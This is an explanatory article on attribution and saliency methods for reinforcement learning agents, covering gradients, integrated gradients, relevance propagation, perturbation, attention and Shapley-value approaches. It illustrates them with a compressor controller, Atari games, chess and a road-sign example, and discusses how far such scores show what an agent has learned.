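# Attribution methods as evidence of what a reinforcement learning agent has learned

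## What a reinforcement learning agent learns and what attribution claims to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts itself to increase the total of these numbers over time, without being shown the right action. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board games and video games, steer robots and run energy systems. The rule an agent learns for choosing actions is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, and people cannot tell what the rule is by reading the weights.

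Attribution methods are one response to that opacity. They score each of the network's inputs by how much it influenced one of the network's outputs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and counts 54 works that explain an agent's choice of action through the importance of its inputs. Of these, 32 use saliency maps, which show the scores as a heatmap over an image. Engineers and researchers often treat such scores as proof that an agent has learned the right things, and some treat a change in the scores during training as a sign of progress or of a fault. Whether the scores support such conclusions depends on exactly what is being claimed.

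### The basic terms, with an air compressor as the example

Factories use compressed air to drive tools, and a controller continually decides how hard the compressors run. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to do this in a simulation of a tool manufacturer's plant. The fullest version of the simulated plant has three 30-kilowatt compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off.

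Every five seconds the agent observes the *state*: the pressure in the tank, a forecast of how much air the plant will draw over the next one to five steps, and the current level of each compressor. Each of these numbers is a state feature. The agent then takes an *action*, here a setpoint for each compressor, and the tank responds. The simulation updates the pressure $p$ by

$$p(t+\Delta t) = p(t) + \frac{\Delta V \cdot p(t)}{V_{\text{storage}}}$$

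where $\Delta V$ is the air that the compressors deliver minus the air that the plant consumes, and $V_{\text{storage}}$ is the storage volume, about 5 cubic metres.

The *reward* is the number that rates each step. In the compressor plant it is minus the sum of three costs: the electricity, a penalty for pressure above a reference level, and a penalty for switching a fixed-speed compressor more often than its manufacturer allows. The reward of a single step is a poor guide to good control, since a switch that costs nothing now can use up an allowance that the controller needs half an hour later. The agent therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, in which distant ones count for less:

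$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Bezold and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.995, so a cost ten minutes away counts about 55 percent as much as the same cost now.

The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns a state into probabilities of actions. The agent also learns a *value estimate*, which predicts the return from a state or from taking a certain action in that state. During training, the algorithm compares an action's outcome with the value estimate and makes the action more probable if it did better than predicted.

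On a representative day of real factory data, the finished controller used about 4 percent less energy than the one in the plant. That figure measures how well the policy performs but doesn't show which inputs drive the policy, so Bezold and colleagues used attribution to investigate.

### What an attribution explains

An attribution is a score for one feature, calculated for a chosen output of the agent at a chosen state or averaged over a chosen set of states. The output may be the probability of an action, the raw score that the network computes for an action before converting scores into probabilities, or a value estimate. A feature's attribution can differ depending on which output is chosen. For example, a feature that adds the same amount to every action's raw score changes the raw scores but not the probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between raw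 scores.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every available move by roughly the same amount. A method that scores pieces by changes in value therefore wrongly marks the queen as important to the bishop move.

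An input can also influence what an agent does without influencing the outcome. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates attributions for behaviour, for outcomes and for predictions of outcomes. It describes a hypothetical self-driving car that follows a road sign at a junction where both turnings lead to the destination over the same distance. The sign determines which way the car turns but has no influence on how far it drives.

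Bezold and colleagues explained the compressor controller with SHAP, a method that uses a formula from game theory to divide an output among the features. In the version with a single compressor, pressure received a score of 0.374, which they read as a shift of 0.374 in the normalised setpoint against a baseline. With several compressors, they explain the sum of all the setpoints, so a feature that raises one setpoint and lowers another by the same amount scores zero. The current compressor levels generally received low scores, although one would expect them to affect how the controller divides work among the compressors. The researchers leave open whether these levels truly matter little, and the choice to explain the sum may partly account for the low scores.

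The scores also depend on which states are used. They come from 120 randomly sampled states, with 1,024 more as the baseline. Random sampling can produce combinations of values that a running plant seldom reaches, so an average over them may poorly represent ordinary operation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

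The compressor study contains a likely example of faithfulness without plausibility. Bezold and colleagues also computed scores for an agent after only five training iterations, and the level of compressor 1 scored highest, ahead of pressure. They describe this input as "incorrectly identified" as the most relevant. But a barely trained network may well respond most strongly to compressor 1, in which case the score correctly describes a flawed network. An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a control panel displayed "raising output because pressure is low" whenever pressure fell below target, without using the network. Engineers would find the message sensible, but it would be the same whatever network was installed.

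Agreement with experts measures how plausible a saliency map is. Puri and colleagues asked three strong chess players to mark the pieces that matter in 100 puzzles, then checked how well different saliency maps picked out those pieces. A high score means that a map resembles an expert's view of the position, but the engine could still have found the move in a different way.

People can also adjust their expectations to fit the result. In one set of plots from the compressor study, high pressure receives strongly negative scores, which fits a controller that throttles back when the tank is full. In a separate test, where pressure rises and falls over time, its scores stay positive throughout. Bezold and colleagues call both patterns physically plausible. The two may be compatible, for instance if the pressure in the second test never rose above its target, but physical plausibility is a weak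 standard if scores of either sign can meet it.

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as a property that depends on the user, which user studies can assess. Faithfulness has no direct measure, because nobody can observe a model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. Researchers instead use proxies, such as changing an input and recording how the output changes. These proxies rely on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that tests several kinds of explanation, still classes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

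### How agents differ from image classifiers

Many attribution methods were first developed to explain image classifiers. Saulières suspects that this is partly why 90 of the works in the survey explain a single action and only 13 explain a sequence of interactions. A classifier only maps an image to a label, but an agent selects a series of actions whose effects can interact over long periods, as Atrey, Clary and Jensen point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019).

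In the compressor plant, the setpoint the controller chooses alters the pressure it reads five seconds later, so the policy helps determine which states it will encounter. Other effects take much longer to appear. Each fixed-speed compressor has an hourly switching allowance that refills a little at every step, and a switch now may lead to a penalty only when a later switch exceeds the allowance. Bezold and colleagues do not list the remaining allowance among the state features, so it gets no attribution, although it directly affects the reward.

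The training data doesn't mark which features ought to matter, because a reward is one number for a whole step. In image classification, by contrast, a photograph labelled "horse" has a horse in it, so a heatmap that highlights a caption at the bottom edge is an obvious warning. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that saliency maps lack a ground truth and that different methods may produce different maps of the same agent.

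An agent's policy keeps changing while it learns. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) observes that explanations have to change with the agent's behaviour. An image classifier also changes during training, but its images stay the same, whereas a new policy takes the agent to new states.

### Four claims that people draw from attributions

People draw claims of very different strength from the same score, and each needs evidence that the score alone does not supply.

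| Claim | What it means for the compressor controller | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The output responds to this feature. | The setpoints change when the pressure reading changes. | Someone must change the feature directly and see the output move as the score implies. |
| The agent's behaviour in its environment depends on the feature. | Over a whole day, the plant would run differently without the demand forecast. | Full runs with the feature altered or withheld must differ from normal runs. |
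| The agent has learned the relation that experts know. | The controller has learned that rising demand calls for more air. | The agent must act correctly in situations where the experts' relation and a shortcut lead to different actions. |
| A change in the score during training shows progress or a fault. | The controller is improving because pressure has overtaken compressor 1 in the ranking. | The change must appear on the same states with the same output and method, and a measured change in behaviour must accompany it. |

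The easiest evidence to get is that an agent's output responds to an input. Bezold and colleagues fixed the pressure at five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, and recorded the setpoints. At the lower pressures, output rose with forecast demand, smoothly in the plant with one compressor and in jumps in the larger plants. This shows, independently of the SHAP scores, that the networks' output responds to the forecast at those states.

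Dependence is harder to establish because the controller can use feedback from the plant to make up for a missing forecast. If the forecast fails and demand rises unannounced, the pressure drops and the controller corrects for the drop a few seconds later. The day's energy bill might hardly change, even if the setpoints respond to the forecast in every state. Running the simulation without a forecast would settle whether the controller depends on it. Bezold and colleagues plot attributions over time as demand rises and falls, but they hold the pressure constant, which removes the link between each action and the next state. Beylier and colleagues argue that saliency profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, and they combine theirs with tests of behaviour. Such further experiments have been uncommon, accompanying only 3 of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues gathered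 from earlier papers.

People have wrongly inferred expert knowledge from heatmaps even in Pong, a video game in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth. Heatmaps of trained agents mark the ball and both paddles. According to *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), such a map led outside reviewers to think that the agent understood it should send the ball past its opponent. But the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the height of the ball, so an agent can locate the ball by watching the paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that when the researchers hid the opponent, an agent that had completely outplayed it could no longer return the ball. The heatmap correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but people misread why the paddle mattered, and a sharper heatmap would not have corrected them. Such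 shortcuts are common among agents trained on video games like Pong. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, simplified such games and found that performance fell steeply across several algorithms and network designs.

Comparing attributions across training is also difficult because the states can change along with the network. Beylier and colleagues use the same inputs for every checkpoint (saved copy of the network), so they can trace a change in the profile to the network's weights, but this does not settle what the change means. In the compressor plant with three machines and a three-step forecast, compressor 1 ranked above both pressure and the first forecast value for the barely trained agent. Bezold and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy had not yet learned sensible control. For the fully trained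 agent, pressure ranks first, but compressor 1 still ranks above the first forecast value under SHAP and below it under a gradient-based measure. An engineer relying on SHAP who treated compressor 1 outranking the forecast as a sign of a fault would therefore have flagged the competent controller too.

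## Gradient, relevance and perturbation methods

Apart from SHAP and its relatives, most attribution methods belong to one of three families. A gradient method calculates how fast an output changes with a small change in an input. A relevance method divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the network, layer by layer. A perturbation method alters part of the input, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. The methods below date from 2015 to 2019, and several began as tools for image classifiers. The compressor study of 2025 still used a gradient-based measure alongside SHAP, and a survey by Saulières from the same year still covers saliency maps of both pixels and objects.

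### Gradients

The gradient of an output $F$ with respect to a feature $x_i$, written $\partial F/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which $F$ changes as $x_i$ changes slightly while the other features stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every input, so a map of thousands of pixels takes little compute.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to agents that play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Their network estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state $s$ separately from the *advantage* $A(s,a)$, which is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average in that state. They drew one map for each estimate:

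$$|\nabla_s V(s)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\nabla_s A(s, a^*)|$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the highest advantage. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlights the horizon, where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map stays mostly dark until a car is directly ahead. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, so the maps don't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the estimate.

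Gradients can also miss an input that decides the action. Suppose a simple controller either runs a compressor or lets it idle. It observes the forecast demand $d$ and the surplus pressure $p$, both in convenient units, and computes a raw score for each action:

$$z_{\text{run}} = \tanh(d), \qquad z_{\text{idle}} = 0.5\,p$$

The function $\tanh$ rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, so beyond a certain demand a higher forecast adds almost nothing to the case for running. At $d=3$ and $p=1$ the scores are 0.995 and 0.5, and the controller runs the compressor. Let $F$ be the lead of running over idling, here 0.495. Its gradients are

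$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial d} = 1-\tanh^2(3) \approx 0.01, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial p} = -0.5$$

Judged by the gradient, pressure matters fifty times as much as the forecast. But if the forecast drops to zero, the lead becomes −0.5 and the controller idles, whereas with zero surplus pressure it still runs. The gradient is correct, since a slightly different forecast would change nothing, but it doesn't measure how much the forecast matters overall. As a policy becomes confident, its action probabilities also become less sensitive to small input changes, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints.

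### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a remedy for this flattening, or saturation. The user picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$ and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

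In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the integral. For the controller, with zero as the baseline for both inputs, the forecast's attribution is $\tanh(3) = 0.995$ and the pressure's is −0.5. The integral includes the steep part of the curve, which the gradient at $d=3$ does not reflect.

The two scores add up to 0.495, the difference between the lead at the actual state and the lead at the baseline. This property, *completeness*, holds in general because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise:

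$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness fixes the total of the attributions but not how that total is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function $F = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each input receives 1/2 when the baseline is (0, 0), but when the baseline is (1, 0), the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1.

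The choice of baseline matters for game-playing agents. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the missing bricks leave black gaps. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for those pixels, so a gap gets a score of zero however much the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless describe integrated gradients as the most widely used method of its kind.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

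Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to break a classifier's output into signed contributions, positive for evidence in favour of a label and negative for evidence against it. Their procedure gives the output unit a relevance equal to the output itself. It then divides the relevance $R_k$ of each unit $k$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

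$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. A unit's own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, which is the conservation rule:

$$F(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

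The formula uses activations instead of slopes, so a saturated unit still passes relevance on. For the controller it produces the same scores as integrated gradients, 0.995 and −0.5.

Bach and colleagues point out that conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible answer. A rule could divide the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution and still preserve the total. The forecast would then receive about 0.33 and the surplus pressure 0.17, which wrongly treats high pressure as a reason to run the compressor. The proportional formula fails in a different way, when the contributions in the denominator cancel out. Users therefore add a small constant or choose different rules for different layers, and the results depend on those choices.

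Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still receive different relevance scores, because the scores depend on the network's internal structure. Relevance could therefore change between checkpoints even if the policy did not. That dependence might be acceptable in a study of how a network reaches its output, but not in a study of behaviour. Integrated gradients avoids the problem because it uses only gradients of the function the network computes.

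### Blurring part of the image

Perturbation methods need only the agent's inputs and outputs. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) gives this as the main reason for their growing popularity. An early version for image classifiers covered part of a picture with a grey square, but the network may respond to the square's own edges and colour.

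Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a local blur instead. They were also dissatisfied with gradient maps, which they found hard to interpret, and suspected that the gradient often points towards images that look nothing like the game. Their altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1-M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

where $I_t$ is the current frame, $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a soft spot centred on pixel $(i,j)$, so the frame is blurred there and sharp elsewhere. The score for that location is

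$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of raw action scores, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred. A second map replaces the action scores with the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel of an 80-by-80 frame, which takes about 256 runs of the network per map.

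The method blurs only the newest frame, so an agent with memory still has information from earlier frames. In Pong, the map showed almost nothing at the ball as it approached the agent's paddle. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the agent hardly needs to track the ball frame by frame because its motion is so predictable. This is plausible, but the agent may well be relying on the ball's position a moment earlier, so the map does not show that it ignores the ball. The formula also gives a location a positive score when blurring it raises every action's raw score equally, even though this leaves the policy unchanged.

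### Masking objects and isolating the chosen action

A blur map shows regions, but people usually explain a game in terms of objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, located objects by sliding a small picture of each one across the frame until it matched. They then painted over one object at a time in the background colour and computed

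$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s_o$ is the state with the object hidden. A positive $w$ means that the object raises the estimate, as food might, and a negative $w$ means that it lowers it. Forty people judged whether such maps belonged to short clips of Ms. Pac-Man. They were right 61 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50.

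$Q(s,a)$ reflects how good the whole situation is as well as how good the action is. Wang and colleagues report that for an agent trained on the game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the gap in value between the best and second-best actions was only about 0.04. Hiding an object can therefore change $Q$ a lot without changing which action the agent chooses, as happens with the white queen in the chess example.

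Puri and colleagues designed their method, SARFA, to score only what bears on the chosen action $\hat a$. It first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much of its share the chosen action loses when a feature is removed, turning $s$ into $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

The queen now scores close to zero, because a shift that is equal for all moves cancels out. A black pawn in the same position causes a different problem. Removing it leaves the value of the chosen bishop move alone but makes another bishop move more attractive, so the chosen move's share falls anyway. SARFA therefore also compares the shares of the remaining actions before and after the removal. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, and combines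 the results:

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The score $S$ is high only if the chosen action's share falls while the relative shares of the other actions stay much the same. In a test with 40 chess players, they solved 72 percent of puzzles with maps based on $S$, 57 percent with no map, 41 percent with maps based on the blur score, and 25 percent with maps based on the object-masking score. These figures measure how useful the maps are to people, not how faithful they are to the engine.

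The method is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 does not change the best policy, but it increases a gap of 0.04 between two actions to 4 and completely changes the shares.

The table below shows how much the methods can differ on the two-input controller. Removed inputs are set to zero, even where the original method would blur them, and the raw scores are used as action values.

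| Method | Output scored | Forecast demand | Surplus pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Lead of running over idling | 0.010 | −0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | Lead of running over idling | 0.995 | −0.500 |
| Relevance propagation | Lead of running over idling | 0.995 | −0.500 |
| Formula of Greydanus and colleagues | Both raw scores | 0.495 | 0.125 |
| Formula of Iyer and colleagues | Raw score for running | 0.995 | 0 |
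| SARFA | Share of running | 0.392 | −0.244 |

The object-masking formula assigns zero to pressure because pressure affects only the score for idling, although enough pressure would make the controller idle. SARFA gives pressure a value outside the intended range of 0 to 1, because removing pressure makes the chosen action, running, more likely. SARFA's formula suits features that support the chosen action, but not features that count against it.

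### Inputs the network has never met

All the removals in that table set an input to zero. If demand in the plant is typically 2, an engineer might replace the forecast with 2 instead. The lead would then fall only from 0.495 to 0.464, and the forecast would seem almost irrelevant.

The main weakness of perturbation is that replacing part of an input can produce a state that never occurs in the environment. Training adjusts a network's responses to the states it encounters. The same weights also determine its response to very different states, but no reward has ever corrected that response. Atrey and colleagues point out that the alterations used to make saliency maps produce images the game could not generate, for which the network's function "may not be well-defined". A high score at the ball may therefore mean that the agent uses the ball, or only that the network reacts strongly to the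 altered patch.

Blurring reduces this problem without removing it, since a normal game of Pong contains no blurred balls. It can also give no score to an area the agent depends on, because blurring the middle of a large, evenly coloured object changes no pixels. Huber and colleagues conclude from their fidelity tests that such maps show sensitivity to one particular kind of perturbation. Integrated gradients has a related weakness, because the line from a black image to a game frame passes through dimmed frames that the agent has never seen. The plain gradient uses the real state, but saturation can hide an important input.

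An agent can respond meaningfully to an unfamiliar image. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) pasted an enemy fish into frames of Seaquest at a time and place where none appeared in training. The agent moved towards it and fired, turned away, then turned back and fired again when the fish was still there.

### Attention maps

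That agent had a saliency map of sorts built into its network. One part of the network turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, and gives each cell a *key* and a *value*, both lists of numbers. (This value is unrelated to the value estimate.) Another part, which carries the agent's memory, issues four *queries*. For each query $q$, the network compares $q$ with the key $K_{ij}$ of every cell and computes a weight $A_{ij}$. It then uses the weights to average the cells' values $V_{ij}$ into a short summary $a$:

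$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q\cdot K_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{q\cdot K_{i'j'}}}, \qquad a = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}V_{ij}$$

The agent chooses its action from these summaries, the queries and its memory. Drawing the weights over the frame gives an attention map without gradients or altered images, but this works only for agents built this way from the start.

An attention weight only multiplies a value, so it doesn't by itself measure influence. A cell with weight 0.9 and value 0.1 adds 0.09 to the summary, while a cell with weight 0.1 and value 5 adds 0.5. Later layers may amplify or discard either contribution. Each cell also combines a patch of pixels with information from earlier frames, so a bright cell doesn't identify what in the current image mattered.

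Mott and colleagues acknowledge that their attention maps may be incomplete, and they checked them in two ways. In Ms. Pac-Man, blur maps of the same agent largely matched its attention maps. On four games, they set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, and the agent's performance did not drop. The agent can therefore do without the dim regions, but it may not need all the bright ones either. Testing that would require suppressing the bright regions one at a time and checking whether the agent's actions change.

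## Shapley values for policies, returns and value estimates

Methods that remove one feature at a time can miss a feature that has a substitute. Suppose a self-driving car reads a road sign that gives the direction and distance of its destination, and either one is enough for it to choose the correct turn. Hiding either one alone doesn't change the car's choice, so both score zero, even though the car would have to guess if both were hidden. Shapley values deal with such cases by considering every combination of features.

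### Dividing an output among the features

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players achieves together. It needs a *characteristic function* $v(C)$, which gives the amount that any subset $C$ of the players would achieve without the others. The share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

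where $F$ is the set of all players and $|C|$ is the number of players in $C$. The square bracket is what $i$ adds by joining $C$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that $i$ adds when the players join one by one in random order.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Let $v$ be 1 for a group of parties that can pass a bill and 0 for any other group. No party has a majority alone, but any two do together, so a party raises $v$ from 0 to 1 only when it joins second. Each party joins second in a third of the possible orderings, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with two seats.

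Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to $v(F)-v(\emptyset)$, the difference between what all the players achieve and what none of them achieve.
- *Linearity*: in a weighted sum of two games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in the two games.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
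- *Nullity*: a player who adds nothing to any group receives zero.

Efficiency corresponds to the completeness of integrated gradients. Dividing the total equally would satisfy the first three axioms but not nullity.

A Shapley explanation of an agent treats the features as the players and divides an output, such as the probability of an action, among them. The axioms determine the scores only once $v$ has been chosen. Because a neural network needs a value for every input, choosing $v$ means making an assumption about what the agent would do given only some of the features.

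### Acting on partial information

The road sign comes from SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), a framework that Beechey, Smith and Şimşek presented in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and extended in 2025. At the first junction, the sign shows an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles. Beechey and colleagues compare two agents that both turn right with probability 1 when they can read the whole sign. Agent A relies on the arrow and guesses without it, while Agent B can also work out which way to turn from the distance.

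| What the agent can read | Probability that A turns right | Probability that B turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two features can join in only two orders, so each score is the average of two differences. For agent A they are

$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)\big] = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = \tfrac12\big[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)\big] = 0$$

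For agent B, each feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so both score 0.25. The two agents drive identically when the signs are intact, so their attributions differ only because they act differently when information is missing.

For a trained network, the researcher has to supply this missing behaviour. One could train a new agent for every subset of features, but those agents would be solving different problems and might have little in common with the original. One could also put a placeholder in the empty inputs, but a network that never saw the placeholder in training has not learned to treat it as missing information. SVERL instead averages the existing policy over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features:

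$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Here $\pi(s',a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s'$, and $p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)$ is the share of the agent's time in states with the known values $s_C$ that it spends in $s'$. This average has the smallest mean squared error relative to the original policy of all policies that depend only on the features in $C$.

The car passes two junctions, one marked with a right arrow and 10 miles, the other with a left arrow and 2 miles. The car always turns right where the distance is 10 miles, so the formula reproduces agent B and gives each feature 0.25, even if the car's network responds only to the arrow.

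### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The function above explains *behaviour*. SVERL defines a second one for *outcomes*, meaning the return that the agent can expect. It assumes that the agent acts on partial information whenever it is in the state $s$ under study, and follows its normal policy everywhere else:

$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad \mu(s_t,a) = \begin{cases}\tilde\pi_s^a(C) & \text{if } s_t = s\\ \pi(s_t,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

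A third function covers *predictions*. It leaves the policy alone and averages the value estimate $\hat v^\pi$ over the matching states:

$$\hat v_s^\pi(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s')$$

In the road-sign example, every turn costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10. Both turnings at the first junction lead to a return of 8. At the second junction, left leads to a return of 9, but right takes the car off the map for a return of −1, so guessing yields 4 on average. The three functions produce these scores:

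| What the scores explain | First junction: direction, distance | Second junction: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction (value estimate) | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The prediction scores at the first junction are negative because the average value over both junctions is 8.5, and the sign shows that the car is at the junction worth 8.

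Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value estimate to explain the agent. Beechey and colleagues use two small games to show why these scores do not identify what contributes to performance. In the first, an agent on a grid moves north from every square until it reaches the goal. The value is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row. In the lower row, the vertical coordinate gets a score of −0.5 because it lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. But the agent would go north even without knowing the coordinate, so its return would be the same.

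In noughts and crosses, the error is the opposite, and features the agent needs score zero. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is zero in every position and every square scores zero. In one example position, the opponent is about to complete a line, and the agent has to see the opponent's two marks to block it. The outcome scores are highest for those two marks. Hiding a feature from the value estimate affects only the forecast, because the agent still sees every feature when it plays, so the resulting score cannot show how much the feature helps the agent.

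Attributions for behaviour can also mislead anyone interested in performance. In another grid, the horizontal coordinate adds more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, yet both contribute equally to the return, because the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst move more likely. In a taxi game, the passenger's destination has a negative outcome score before pickup, because an agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting tends to drive to the destination. The score averages over many partly informed agents that never drive the taxi, so a negative score doesn't mean that the fully informed agent would do better without the destination.

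### What it means to use a feature

SVERL's average over matching states is the *conditional* treatment of unknown features. The *marginal* treatment keeps the known values and fills in the others from the background distribution, whether or not the combination makes sense. For any function $f$ of the features, the two are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_C = x_C\big], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\big]$$

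where $X_{\bar C}$ stands for the unknown features. They agree if the features are independent, which is rare in a physical plant or a video game.

Beechey and colleagues use the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ to show the difference. It ignores $x_2$, so the marginal score of $x_2$ is always zero. Now suppose that both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that their correlation is 0.8, and that both equal 1 at the moment. Someone who knows only $x_2$ would expect $x_1$ to be 0.8. The conditional score of $x_2$ is therefore

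$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0.4$$

and $x_1$ receives only 0.6, although it alone determines the output.

The same thing happens in the car example if one network responds only to the arrow and another only to the distance. Both networks get conditional scores of 0.25 for direction and 0.25 for distance, because they act identically on every sign along the route. With marginal scores, the first network gets 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, and the second gets the reverse. But computing marginal scores involves running the networks on signs that the car never meets, such as a left arrow with 10 miles, which is also the main weakness of perturbation methods.

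Sarpong and Commey write that the characteristic function is often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of attribution, and researchers disagree about it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows how marginal averaging evaluates a model in regions with little or no training data. But *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that marginal scores help with debugging because they can show whether a model depends on a person's weight or on the closely related body mass index. Marginal scores are also much easier to estimate. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application.

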